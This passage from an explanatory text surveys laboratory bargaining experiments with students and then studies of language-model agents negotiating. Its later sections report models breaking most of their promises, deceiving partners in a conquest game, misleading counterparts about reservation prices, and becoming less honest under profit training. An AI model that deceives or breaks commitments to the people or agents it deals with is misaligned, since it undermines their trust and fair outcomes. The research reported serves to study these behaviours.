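If proposers hold back because they don't know what voters will accept, they should do better when they can ask. Agranov and Tergiman tested this with 235 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Ninety-five played 15 games without messages, 110 played 15 with them, and 30 played the long version described above. After every game, the computer put the students into new groups of five and gave them new identification numbers. Fifty tokens were worth a dollar. In the games with messages, members could chat publicly or privately until the proposer submitted a division.

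In the last five games, proposers whose proposals passed at the first vote kept an average of 110 tokens without messages and 144 with them. About 86% of proposals passed at the first vote in both versions, so proposers took more without facing more rejections. Over all 15 games, 72% of agreements reached at the first vote left two members with little or nothing when there were no messages, compared with 87% when there were. The share of equal five-way splits fell from 17% without messages to 5% with them.

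The messages were mostly about what share a voter wanted in return for a yes vote. In one group, a voter wrote "Hi shoot me 40 for an auto yes", while two others asked for 50. In another, the proposer asked a voter what share would secure their vote. The voter said 50, the proposer suggested 40, and the voter replied "Sure". By the last five games, at least one voter named an acceptable share in 93% of conversations, and voters started about three quarters of these discussions. Appeals to fairness were rare, and by the end fewer than 5% of voters made one in any given game.

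Voters named shares ranging from 30 to 75 tokens, most often 50. A proposer who could read these numbers no longer had to guess which voters would accept less. The numbers were also reliable, because voters who were offered at least the share they had named voted yes 96% of the time.

Kept promises are weaker evidence of honesty here than they seem, because voters would have kept most of them out of self-interest alone. A voter who turns down 50 tokens gets an average of about 40 in the next round, so a promise to accept 50 is what Farrell and Rabin call self-committing, meaning that the voter has an interest in keeping it. Only promises to accept less than about 40 test a voter's honesty, because the voter could expect to gain by breaking them.

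### Bidding for a place

The messages also let voters compete with one another, much like sellers in an auction. Proposers tended to pick the two voters who had asked for the least. Agranov and Tergiman found that a lower request improved a voter's chance of being picked only because it was more likely to be one of the two lowest. Once they accounted for this ranking, the amount itself made no clear difference.

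Requests fell as the students gained experience. They were about 10 tokens higher in the second game than in the last, with no clear decline after the eighth. Agranov and Tergiman attribute the fall to competition and point out that voters asked for less after a game in which the proposer had left them out. But being left out lowered requests by only about 0.9 tokens, so most of the fall must have come from something that affected everyone, such as learning what proposers were willing to pay.

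Voters rarely competed by haggling openly, and they lowered a request during a conversation in only about 5% of games. They sent almost 90% of their messages about shares privately, so they usually couldn't see what their rivals had asked for. Proposers could have lied about rivals' requests to get voters to ask for less, but Agranov and Tergiman report that they didn't.

If a proposer who keeps 144 tokens gives the rest to two partners, each gets 53. The same calculation for the games without messages gives 70, so with messages the amount a partner received for a vote fell more than halfway to the predicted 40. The experiment can't separate the effect of better information from that of competition, because the chat window provided both at once.

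### Bids too low to believe

Baranski and Kagel found an even larger effect at Ohio State University in a smaller, simpler game. Three students divided $30, two votes were enough to pass a proposal, and the money kept its full value after a failed vote. In equilibrium, the proposer gets $20, one partner gets $10 and the other voter gets nothing. In the main version with messages, the proposer could write privately to each voter for up to three minutes, but the voters couldn't write to each other.

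In the last five of ten games, proposers kept $14.60 on average without messages and $19.00 with them. Half of the agreements without messages gave the proposer and one partner $15 each, compared with 3.5% of those with messages. Results in the first game were about the same with and without messages, so the students had to learn how to use the chat.

Voters quickly learned to argue against each other. In the first game, voters in half of the groups called for the other voter to get nothing. This rose to 88% of groups in the second game and stayed near that level. Voters usually did this to leave more money for the proposer to share with them. Proposers also became more aggressive. In the first five games, 14% of agreements followed a conversation in which the proposer tried to find the lowest shares the voters would accept, and this rose to 29% in the last five. These proposers kept almost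 $21 on average. Proposers who waited for voters to make offers kept nearly as much by the end, just over $19.

Voters were also more likely to accept small shares when messages were allowed. In Baranski and Kagel's statistical model of the votes, the chance that a voter accepts a division close to the equilibrium is 14.8% without messages and 85.6% with them. Talk may not have changed what any voter was willing to accept, because messages also let a proposer make a low offer to someone who has just asked for it instead of to an unknown voter.

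Proposers were wary of very low requests, though. When the lower of two requests was between $1 and $3, they almost always paid the other voter instead. They accepted about half of the lowest requests between $4 and $6, and most of those of $7 or more. Their caution was justified, because voters who made very low requests were more likely to go back on them. With no cost of delay, another round is worth $10 on average, so a voter offered the $2 they asked for does better by voting no.

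Even so, most partners kept their promises. When a proposer formed a minimum winning coalition and offered exactly what the partner had asked for, the proposal failed 17% of the time. Partners broke their promises more often than in the five-player game, where a failed vote destroyed a fifth of the tokens and so gave players a reason to accept.

Some proposers tried to reduce the risk by offering more than the voter had requested. They did so in 29% of these coalitions, adding $1.90 on average, and 9% of those proposals failed. When proposers offered less than the request, 40% failed.

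The extra payment doesn't seem to have been worthwhile on average. For example, a proposer who pays exactly what a voter asked for might keep $20 if the vote passes and expect $10 if it fails. With a 17% risk of failure, this proposer makes about $18.30 on average. Offering $1.90 more lowers the risk to 9% but also lowers the average to about $17.35. Proposers may still have been right to pay more if they did so mainly for voters they distrusted.

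### Voters who agree to block a proposal

When voters can talk to each other, they can agree to reject a low offer and split the money themselves. Baranski and Kagel ran two more sessions in which all three players could write to one another. Players kept the same ID numbers after a failed vote, so two voters could find each other again and carry out their plan.

When voters could talk to each other, proposers kept an average of $17.60 in the last five games, compared with $19.00 when voters couldn't. The difference is only weakly significant, and was not significant in one of the tests. Voters discussed blocking a proposal in 42% of the games where they could talk. In about three quarters of these discussions, they also planned how to divide the money afterwards, usually in two equal shares of $15.

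In 63% of these equal-split pacts, one of the two voters broke the pact by accepting the proposer's offer, for an average of $12.10. In two others, the voters rejected the proposal, but the draw picked the same proposer again. The voters carried out their plan in the remaining five.

The voters who broke a pact were probably acting in their own interest. If both voters intend to honor the pact, the next draw picks one of them two times out of three, and each then gets $15. Otherwise, the old proposer is picked again, keeps $20 and buys one vote for $10, so the two voters get $5 each on average. The pact is worth about $11.67 to each voter, slightly less than the $12.10 that the typical defector received. A proposer can break the pact by offering one voter a little more than it is worth.

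The pact still forced the proposer to pay more than the $10 a voter should accept without one. But the gain went to whichever voter broke the pact, and the other usually got nothing. The voters also weakened their position by continuing to bid against each other. In 77.5% of all negotiations, at least one of them suggested to the proposer that the other should get nothing.

Blocking should be even harder when delay shrinks the resource. In the GPU-hours game, two failed votes would destroy more than a third of the GPU-hours before a pact could give anything to agents who were unlucky in the draw. A pact there would also need three members to block a proposal backed by the proposer and two partners.

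### When the proposer needs every vote

Under unanimity, no voter has to fear being replaced by someone who would accept less. Agranov and Tergiman repeated their five-player experiment under this rule with 155 students from the same university, again with 250 tokens and a chat window. They ran these sessions at around the same time as the majority-rule sessions. In equilibrium, the proposer gets 90 tokens and each of the others gets 40.

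When people could not send messages, proposers whose first proposal passed kept an average of 64 tokens in the last five games. But 44% of first proposals failed, up from 6% in the first game, and groups lost about 15% of their tokens to delay. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* also reports that first proposals fail more often under unanimity than under less demanding rules, and more often in larger groups.

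When people could send messages before the vote, proposers kept 50 tokens, exactly a fifth of the total. Ninety-four percent of the first proposals that passed gave everyone the same share. Only 7% of first proposals failed, and groups lost about 1% of their tokens.

Talk reduced the proposers' earnings less than these figures suggest. Across all agreements, including delayed ones, the member whose proposal passed got an average of 52.1 tokens without messages and 49.5 with them, a difference too small to be meaningful. The other members got about 40 tokens each without messages and about 49 with them. Nearly all of their gain came from tokens that delay would otherwise have destroyed.

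Under majority rule, the students had mostly used the chat window to send private bids. Under unanimity, more than 90% of those who discussed the game wrote only to the whole group. A private bid has little purpose when the proposer must pay everyone anyway. In the last five games under unanimity, 80% of the relevant conversations included an appeal to fairness, such as "Let's just do 50 each", and 21% included someone asking for a share in exchange for a vote.

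It is less clear whether the appeals persuaded anyone. In 12 of the 75 groups in the last five games, nobody wrote anything before the first proposal, and more than 80% of those proposers still suggested an equal split. By then, they had seen equal splits pass in game after game. The messages may therefore have established a convention early on that later held without them. They had an effect from the first game, when 80% of proposals with messages were equal splits, compared with 44% without.

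### When there is nobody else to ask

A responder in a two-person game is just as hard to replace. Agranov and Tergiman describe an experiment by Alvin Roth on the ultimatum game, in which one player makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the other. Some pairs could not talk beforehand, some discussed the game face to face, and others could discuss only social topics. Communication reduced disagreements and increased the responder's share.

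Talking can help even someone with no power to refuse. James Andreoni and Justin Rao studied the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum and the other has to accept the result. According to Agranov and Tergiman, the divider kept $8.50 on average when nobody could write, between $7.00 and $7.60 when the receiver could, and $9.40 when only the divider could.

Someone who asks for a fair share in these games risks little by doing so, unlike a voter who has rivals under majority rule.

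### Dividing what the group produced

Talk doesn't always help the proposer, even when voters are replaceable. People may also care about who produced the resource. In *Communication in Multilateral Bargaining with Joint Production*, Baranski and Cox (2019) had 252 students at Virginia Commonwealth University create the money before dividing it. Each member of a three-person group received 50 tokens and could invest any number of them in a common fund, which then grew by 80%. A randomly chosen proposer suggested how to divide the fund, and two votes out of three passed the proposal. The equilibrium again gives the proposer two thirds. As in Baranski and Kagel's main experiment, the proposer could write privately to each voter, but the voters couldn't write to each other.

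These conditions favor a proposer who wants to play one voter against the other. Yet proposers kept only about 37 to 42% of the fund, and their share did not differ significantly between games with and without messages. Most agreements gave something to all three members. When one proposer suggested splitting the fund with a voter and giving the third member nothing, the voter answered "Nah.. not worth my soul". Proposers tried to make voters undercut each other in at most about 3% of conversations.

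The students mostly discussed what each person deserved. When everyone could see the investments, at least one voter argued for shares in proportion to them in 47% of conversations. When investments were hidden, voters argued more often for equal shares, and many told the proposer how much they had put in. Proposers tended to reward larger contributions, which gave voters a reason to exaggerate, but only 24% of the reported investments were too high. People who had invested little were the most likely to exaggerate.

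This mostly honest talk made groups richer. When investments were hidden, people invested an average of 15 tokens if they couldn't send messages later and 25 if they could. They invested before the chat opened, so they seem to have expected that they could claim credit afterwards. When investments were visible, messages made no significant difference.

The table compares the share proposers kept in these experiments. The figures for the fixed-sum experiments come from the last five games and, where there were five players, cover only proposals that passed at the first vote.

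| Game | Without talk | With talk | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five players, majority rule | 44% | 58% | 68% |
| Three players, majority rule, private talk | 49% | 63% | 67% |
| Same, with a jointly produced fund and visible investments | 42% | 37% | 67% |
| Same, with a jointly produced fund and hidden investments | 38% | 42% | 67% |
| Five players, unanimity | 26% | 20% | 36% |

Talk clearly raised the proposer's share only when the proposer could replace one voter with another and nobody had earned a claim to the money. The evidence that replaceable voters matter is fairly strong, because the two five-player experiments differed only in the voting rule. The evidence about earned claims is weaker because Baranski and Cox ran no version with a fixed sum, so their results have to be compared with experiments at other universities.

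Nobody has earned the GPU-hours in the running example, so private messages should help the proposer if the agents behave like these students. But if the five teams had each paid for part of the cluster, their agents might argue about contributions instead of bidding against each other.

### Claims about strength

In the voting experiments, voters' messages were usually about what they would accept. People can also make claims about how well they would do without an agreement. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested whether people make such claims more honestly to a mediator than to their opponent, with 144 participants at Columbia University.

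Two players had to share 100 points. Each was either strong or weak, and only that player knew which. If they failed to agree, they fought, and the 100 points shrank to 70. Two players of equal strength then got 35 each, but a strong player facing a weak one took all 70. What a player would get from a fight therefore depended on the opponent's hidden strength as well as their own.

When the players communicated directly, each could claim to be strong, admit to being weak or stay silent. They then simultaneously demanded 30, 50 or 70 points, or walked out. Demands that added up to more than 100 led to a fight. A weak player had good reason to claim strength, since the opponent might then demand only 30.

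In the other main version, the players sent their messages to a computer that acted as mediator. It could recommend a split, which took effect only if both players accepted, or it could refuse to mediate, which meant a fight. Everyone knew its program. When strong and weak players were equally likely, it followed these rules:

| Claims | Computer's response |
|---|---|
| Both weak | 50 each |
| One strong, one weak | 70 for the strong player with probability 5/8, otherwise 50 each |
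| Both strong | 50 each with probability 1/2, otherwise refuses to mediate |

The possibility of refusal discourages weak players from claiming to be strong. If everyone else is honest and accepts the recommendations, a weak player expects the same 43.75 points whether they lie or tell the truth.

The program is also designed to withhold some information. A strong player who gets a recommendation of 50 can't tell whether the opponent claimed to be strong or weak. If all claims are honest, the chance that the opponent is strong is four in seven. Refusing would then earn 35 points against a strong opponent and 70 against a weak one, an average of exactly 50, so the strong player has no reason to refuse. In this equilibrium the players should reach a peaceful agreement 87.5% of the time, more than they could by communicating directly.

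The computer mediator made people more honest. When strong and weak players were equally likely, weak players admitted their weakness in 31% of direct messages and 57% of messages to the mediator. When only a third of players were strong, the figures were 30% and 64%.

But peaceful agreements were no more frequent with the computer than without it, and less frequent than in the best equilibrium. Casella and colleagues attribute this partly to that equilibrium's fragility. A strong player who receives a recommendation of 50 is indifferent between accepting and fighting. If even a few weak players falsely claim strength, the opponent is more likely to be weak than the calculation assumes, and the strong player does better by fighting. The game also has other, less peaceful equilibria. Players usually lost little by departing from their best choices, but together these departures led to many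 more fights.

Casella and colleagues also had participants act as mediators who followed no fixed program. Weak players were truthful with these mediators more often than with their opponents, but less often than with the computer. Players reached agreement slightly less often than when they talked directly.

Honest messages are therefore not enough to produce agreement. The experiment has no proposer, and neither player can make a deal with anyone else, so it is only a partial guide to the voting game. It suggests that a company could get more truthful reports from the teams' agents by collecting the reports confidentially and committing to a published rule for using them, but the agents might not agree any sooner.

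### Students, small sums and strangers

All of the new experiments with messages took place at American universities, mostly or entirely with students, and the stakes were small. In Agranov and Tergiman's games, five people divided the equivalent of $5, so a vote sold for 50 tokens brought in a dollar. Talk raised the proposer's average share by 34 tokens, or 68 cents. People might bargain differently over their salary or a year's research budget. But Baranski and Kagel had people divide $30, with one game in ten chosen for payment, and found a similar effect, so it does not seem to depend on stakes as small as $5.

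There were also fewer independent observations than participants. The students changed groups after every game, so one aggressive proposer could influence many others in the same session. Agranov and Tergiman had only three sessions with messages under each voting rule, and Baranski and Kagel had three with private messages. The main effects are large enough to stand out anyway, but the smaller ones, such as the effect of letting voters talk to each other, are much less certain.

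Finally, the players were anonymous and soon moved on to new groups. A voter who broke a promise didn't risk losing that proposer's trust in later games, and a proposer who left someone out had little reason to fear revenge. Baranski and Kagel suggest that repeated meetings might soften the bargaining and give players more reason to keep their promises. They also note that their players, unlike most real legislators, had no policy goals or ideological commitments. A legislator who cares about the content of a law may be harder to replace than a student who wants ten dollars.

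## What AI agents say when they bargain, and whether it holds

When a student asked for 40 tokens, the proposer understood the message, and the student usually voted yes to an offer of 40. AI agents can fail at either step. In an early experiment, learning agents that each pursued their own reward did not learn to send meaningful messages. Language models understand one another from the start, so the remaining questions are whether their messages are true and whether they act on them.

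### Agents that had to invent a language

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of neural networks to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. The agents valued the items differently, and neither could see the other's values. On its turn, an agent could propose a division, which took effect if the other accepted it. It could also send a string of symbols that had no fixed meaning and committed it to nothing. The agents learned only from rewards, over 64 million practice games. The number of turns varied at random, because with a fixed limit one agent could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

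The researchers then compared ways of communicating. Agents that each pursued their own reward obtained 75% of the best possible joint reward when they could exchange only symbols, 77% when they could exchange nothing, and 87% when they could exchange both symbols and visible proposals. The middle half of the results with both ranged from 81% to 95%, the same as with proposals alone, so the symbols seem to have added nothing. Most messages repeated a single symbol.

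A symbol means nothing until a listener responds to it, and a listener has no reason to respond until the symbols carry information. Agents rewarded for their combined total overcame this problem, reaching 99% of the best possible result with symbols alone, compared with 95% in silence. Self-interested agents also had a reason to exaggerate what they wanted, so a symbol that acquired a meaning could easily lose it. Cao and colleagues suspect that the agents' lack of memory made this worse, because an agent that forgets earlier games cannot punish a liar.

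Language models remove only the first obstacle. Training on human writing gives two models a shared meaning for "I need at least 40 hours" before they play, but they still have a reason to exaggerate.

### Do agents keep their word?

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of promise-keeping, though the models did not make the promises themselves. Each model was shown the rules of a game for three to five players, the public announcement it had supposedly made, and the other players' announcements. It then chose its action in private. Nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each played six single-round games. They broke 56.6% of the promises on average, from 29.4% for the smaller of two Qwen models to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

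Some of the broken promises hurt nobody. In one game, each player pays $2 per unit of effort, and everyone receives $3 for each unit of the lowest effort in the group. A player that promised 4 units when another promised 2 can cut its own effort to 2 and save $4 without lowering anyone's reward. Models broke their promises for gain 72.9% of the time when they could do so without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when the gain came at the group's expense.

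Another game shows more clearly how little the promises affected what the players did. Each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. In a group of three, a player that promised all five tokens but keeps them gains 2.5 tokens, and each of the others loses 2.5. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the larger Qwen model broke 83% of their promises in this game, whatever the size of the group. A model that never contributed anything would also break 83% of its promises if it promised each amount from zero to five equally often, because it would keep only the one in six that were promises to contribute nothing. These models probably chose the most profitable action regardless of what they had promised.

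The models' written reasoning supports this interpretation. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 examine 20,428 broken promises. For most models, it usually found little or no sign in the reasoning that the model had noticed it was breaking a promise. However, the reasoning may leave out part of what led to the choice.

This is roughly what the theory of cheap talk predicts for an agent that wants only its own payoff, and the models were prompted to maximize their payout. D's promise to accept 30 hours should fail for the same reason. The result is weaker evidence about promises that agents make themselves, though Shi and colleagues expect that models would break those too.

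The evidence from a longer game is more favorable. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a four-player conquest game similar to the board game *Risk*. Players privately negotiate truces and support in ordinary language, and no rule enforces their agreements. Forty people from a university played 82 games against three AI opponents each, and AI agents also played one another from the same starting positions. The AI agents kept 70.2% of their agreements and the people 65.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7%, significantly more than the people.

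Gemini 3.1 Pro's private explanations of its moves showed that it also deceived more often than the AI agents as a whole, sending a deceptive message in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the whole group. An agent can therefore keep most of its agreements and still mislead its partners about its plans. Deception seems to have helped the agents win, since their win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7% when the researchers' prompt encouraged deception where necessary.

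At least two things could explain why agents kept more promises in this game. A player that breaks a truce may need the same opponent's help a few turns later, whereas nobody could react to a broken promise in the single-round games. The agents had also negotiated the agreements themselves, and many of the terms probably suited them. No experiment here separates the two explanations. The same caution applies to the promises the students kept.

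### Do they tell the truth about their limits?

In a sale, the equivalent of a reservation share is a reservation price, the lowest price a seller would accept or the highest a buyer would pay. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested whether language models tell the truth about this price. Two copies of a model haggled over groceries and other cheap goods for up to six rounds. In each round, both sent a message and a price at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price matched or exceeded the seller's. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit lay between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so at least one price always suited both.

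Each agent knew its own limit, and the researchers varied whether it also knew the other's. In some games both agents did, in some only the buyer or only the seller did, and in others neither did. An agent that did not know the other's limit still knew the range it came from. Each of the five models played 320 games.

GPT-5.2 rated the messages for honesty and trust on scales from 0 to 4. For honesty, 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, and 2 means withholding information without lying. When only one side knew both limits, that side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty with every model. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price just above its cost. The uninformed side was slightly too trusting, averaging 2.3 to 2.7 on a scale where 2 means weighing the other side's claims critically and 4 means trusting them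 completely.

In theory, the informed side should get most of the gain from trading. Instead, the uninformed side got more than half with every model:

| Model | Buyer's share when only the seller knew both limits | Seller's share when only the buyer knew both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

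Suppose the seller would accept as little as $1.50 and the buyer would pay up to $2.50. A buyer that gets 70% of the $1 gain pays $1.80, even though the seller knew the buyer's limit and the buyer could only guess the seller's.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed agent set a demanding price and the informed agent conceded toward it. The uninformed agent's credulity cannot explain the result, because believing the informed agent's claims should have moved the price in the informed agent's favor. Knowing both limits may also have hurt the informed agent, because it could work out the even split and would lose ground if it aimed for that while the other agent pushed for a good price. When both agents knew both limits, all five models divided the gain fairly evenly, with 50 to 56% going to the buyer.

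The experiment does not show whether a dishonest model earns more than an honest one, because each model played only against itself. When two copies trade, one gains what the other loses, so a model's average share is about half the gain however much it lies.

Training on profit made agents both tougher and less honest. The researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, for its own profit when bargaining against an untrained copy. A trained buyer moved the price in its favor by about 45% of the available gain, and its honesty rating fell by about a third of a point. With one training method, a trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, which left the buyer worse off than not trading, and the seller's honesty rating fell by as much as 0.72 points. When the researchers trained both sides together, the agents closed fewer deals and lost up to 14% of the total gain. Training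 mainly changed the agents' prices. Their messages often remained bland and friendly, so a person who read only the messages might not notice the effects of training.

### Exaggeration that is easy to undo

In Crawford and Sobel's model, if D's job needs between 0 and 100 hours and D wants 12 hours more than the job needs, D can credibly reveal only whether the need is above or below 26 hours. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight language models in this position and collected 39,569 messages.

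The models revealed far more than the theory allows. They usually stated a number that was almost exactly their true need plus the extra amount they sought. For example, a model that needed 40 hours and sought 12 more would write 52. The researchers scored the messages from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully revealing the need). When the models sought the equivalent of 12 extra hours, the average score was 0.82, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. This average excludes Llama 3.3 70B, which often ignored the required format. It made almost no difference whether the prompt stressed honesty or told the model to maximize its own payoff.

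A listener that knows the pattern can subtract 12 and recover the true need. In the theory, D would anticipate this and exaggerate more, but the models did not. They had little reason to, because each message was a separate task and they never saw how the listener responded.

The listener was a statistical program that had learned the relationship between messages and needs, so the experiment doesn't show whether another AI agent would believe the numbers. With this listener, the speaker did better by being open. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the equilibrium has, most did worse. The more advanced models could follow the hint, and Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84 to 99% of its messages, so a lack of ability doesn't explain why these models revealed so much. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that people in laboratory experiments also often reveal more than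 the theory predicts.

The grocery sellers looked more devious than these advisors, partly because they had a price to defend over several rounds. But both groups slanted what they said in their own favor without gaining from it. If the agents of five teams all inflated their requests by the same amount, the company could still see which team needed the most hours, but it would be misled if some agents exaggerated more than others.

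### Telling more than they should

An agent can also weaken its position by being too open. In the GPU task by Juneja and colleagues, the agent for a language-research team may say publicly that the team needs at least 75 of the 200 GPUs and would ideally get 100. It should keep other facts secret, including that the team can extend its deadline from 45 to 60 days for a 10% penalty if it gets at least 85 GPUs, and that $1 million of extra funding depends on results that require at least 90. The agent earns points for a larger allocation and loses points if the others can work out its secrets from the conversation.

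In one of the benchmark's example conversations, a team lead's agent negotiates with an agent that allocates GPUs. Although nobody has tried to trick it, the team lead's agent answers a routine question by revealing that its team could finish the project with fewer GPUs if they worked overtime. The allocator now has a good reason to offer the team fewer GPUs, and the team's employees may have to work that overtime.

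Across all 158 tasks in the benchmark, most of which don't involve GPUs, GPT-4o disclosed private information in 59.9% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 50.5%, although their instructions told them to protect it. Agents disclosed more in longer conversations. Some disclosure was unavoidable because the researchers designed the tasks to be hard to complete without revealing anything. Even with this disclosure, the agents failed to reach a consensus in 49% of the tasks.

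*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found similar disclosures in a simulated house sale between copies of small OpenAI models. Sellers often revealed their lowest acceptable price early in the negotiation, against their instructions. The models also sometimes lied. o4-mini invented an alternative offer in 7% of negotiations, compared with 3% for people.

These models are all old now. In the grocery sales, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic mostly misled the other side about their limits instead of revealing them. Models may therefore reveal their limits less often now, but the tasks are too different to show how much less.

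### Do messages change the deal?

The house sale also tested whether words matter. The buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept $225,000. In one version the two sides negotiated in ordinary language, and in the other they exchanged only numbers.

| Negotiators | Median price with words | Median price with numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
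| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 |

Removing the words changed no model's median price by more than $500, a twentieth of the bargaining range, and made the negotiations slightly shorter.

The text of the prompt affected the outcome much more than the agents' messages to each other did. In further tests, Shah and colleagues used six scenarios that varied the two sides' fallbacks and time pressure, and ran them with and without a description of the house and its neighborhood. GPT-4.1-mini settled at a median of $225,000 in all six scenarios without the description, and at $230,000 to $233,800 with it. The description hardly affected GPT-4o-mini's settlements.

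People in this experiment also agreed on the same price with and without words. Each side had only one possible partner, so neither could use messages to find somebody who would accept less. The large effect of talk among Agranov and Tergiman's students appeared when a proposer could choose between voters. But in Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, also two-sided, removing the messages did change some models' splits. The house sale alone is therefore not enough to conclude whether messages affect how language models in general divide a resource.

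Messages can also make agents more predictable. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small open models played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating but both do better if both cooperate. In one version, each agent sent a one-sentence message before each choice. In most combinations of model and setting, the messages made the average cooperation rate change more smoothly from round to round. The study measured this steadiness, not how much the agents earned.

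*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), a larger follow-up, tested about 19,200 pairs of agents in four games that ranged from conflict to common interest. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. With messages, the share of rounds in which both agents chose the cooperative action also rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game, and agents earned 0.4 to 1.0 points more per round on a scale from 0 to 5.

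Most of the effect on steadiness came from two of the four models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3. Without messages, they switched back and forth in more than 90% of rounds, even in a game where one action was always better. Messages largely stopped this. Gemma 2 and Falcon 3 changed far less, by 14.5 and 8.3 points. The messages may therefore have corrected a peculiar weakness of small models, which stronger models may not share. The agents in these games also had no resource to divide. Messages might similarly help bargainers by making their offers and votes more consistent, but neither study tests this.

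### The effect of tone

Tone seems to matter most when a listener has little other information. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes an agent for the GLEE competition. Ordinary code calculates the agent's offers using Rubinstein's bargaining formula, and a language model writes the message that goes with them, appealing to one of five moral themes: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity.

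The themes made a clear difference in GLEE's persuasion game, where a seller knows whether a product is good and the buyer must decide whether to trust the seller's recommendation. Buyers bought after 65.8% of messages about loyalty and 30.9% of messages about care. Part of this gap arose because half of the messages about care honestly advised the buyer not to buy. Among messages that recommended buying, the rates were 68.4% for loyalty and 49.8% for care.

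In bargaining over a sum of money, the relationship between theme and acceptance was barely detectable, and in price negotiations it was not statistically significant. Arnold's explanation is that a bargainer can see the offer itself, while the buyer in the persuasion game depends on the seller's words. An agent offered 40 hours can compare them with its continuation value, however the proposer describes them.

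These are correlations from one person's agent. The agent chose its themes based on what had worked before, so some may have appeared more often when buyers were ready to buy anyway. A proper test would assign the themes at random.

Warmth may help agents reach an agreement more than it helps them get a good share. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition with over 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. According to Shah and colleagues' summary, agents that came across as warm reached agreement more often and were better at finding deals that gave both sides more. If the five teams all value GPU-hours equally, a warm tone could raise the total value only by preventing failed votes.

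### Would AI voters underbid each other?

Students competed for a place in the proposer's coalition by asking for less than their rivals. No published study seems to test whether AI voters do the same. Most experiments with AI messages have only two bargainers, or no proposer who needs votes. The majority-rule games in Ali's study come closest, because the proposer needed only one of two other votes. But the proposer chose from a fixed list of plans, so a voter couldn't simply offer to accept a few points less.

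A test could have five agents divide 250 hours by majority vote, much as in the running example, with private messages before the proposal in one version and without them in another. The agents would play many games and remember the results, but get new partners and names each time, as the students did. The students lowered their requests only with experience, so a single game might not show the effect.

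If the agents were bidding for votes, their requests should fall over time, proposers should pick the two voters who ask for the least, and proposers should keep more with messages than without. A version that requires unanimity would serve as a check, because agents have no reason to underbid each other when the proposer needs every vote.

A test with AI agents could also separate the effect of better information from the effect of competition between voters, which the experiment with students could not do. Researchers can repeat the same vote with a language model hundreds of times, vary the offer, and find the share at which the model starts to vote yes. They could then give the proposer this information in a version without messages. If proposers kept more when voters could also send messages, competition between voters would be the likely reason.

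Bids below 40 hours would be the most informative, since a voter can expect 40 if the proposal fails. The models that gave away most of the gain when trading chips might quickly underbid and then accept what they had asked for. Models that treat promises the way Shi and colleagues' models did might ask for 30 hours to get into the coalition and then vote no. Proposers would then have to learn to distrust low bids, as the students at Ohio State did when a voter asked for only a dollar or two.

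## When the agents do not know the same things about the game

In the running example, the proposer offers D 40 hours because it knows what D could expect to get by refusing. What D expects depends on how the next proposer would behave, so the current proposer also has to know what D believes about the other agents. Some of the predictions need many such layers of knowledge, while others need hardly any.

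Suppose A and B divide 100 hours with a discount factor of δ = 0.9. With one round, A only has to know that B prefers a tiny share to nothing. With two rounds, A offers B 90 hours because it expects B to reject anything less and wait for the last round. A must therefore know B's discount factor and know that B expects A to accept almost nothing at the end. With three rounds, A must know that B knows that A expects to take everything in the last round. Each extra round adds another layer of knowledge about what the other agent knows. A game without a last round has infinitely many layers, and common knowledge includes all of them.

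A voter in a final round only has to compare the offer with its own fallback, so gaps in knowledge about the game mostly affect agents that make offers or have to decide whether to wait.

### Private values and missed deals

An agent may know its own fallback but not the other side's. Suppose team C has a spare block of hours that team A would like to buy with internal credits. The block is worth either 0 or 80 credits to C and either 20 or 100 credits to A. All four combinations are equally likely, and each agent knows only its own value. A sale is worthwhile in three of the four combinations, with gains of 20, 100 and 20 credits, so the average gain across all four is 35 credits.

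If a procedure completes every worthwhile sale, an A whose value is 100 can pretend that it is 20. It then gets the block half the time, when C's value is 0. It pays at most 10 credits on average, because an agent whose value really was 20 would not take part if it had to pay more. Pretending therefore earns A at least 40 credits (half of 100, minus 10), so the procedure must leave A at least 40 when it honestly reports 100. C must likewise get at least 40 when its value is 0, because it could pretend that its value is 80. A's value is 100 half the time and C's value is 0 half the time, so together they must receive at least 40 credits on average. The sales produce only 35 on average, so some worthwhile sales must fail unless an outsider adds the missing 5 credits.

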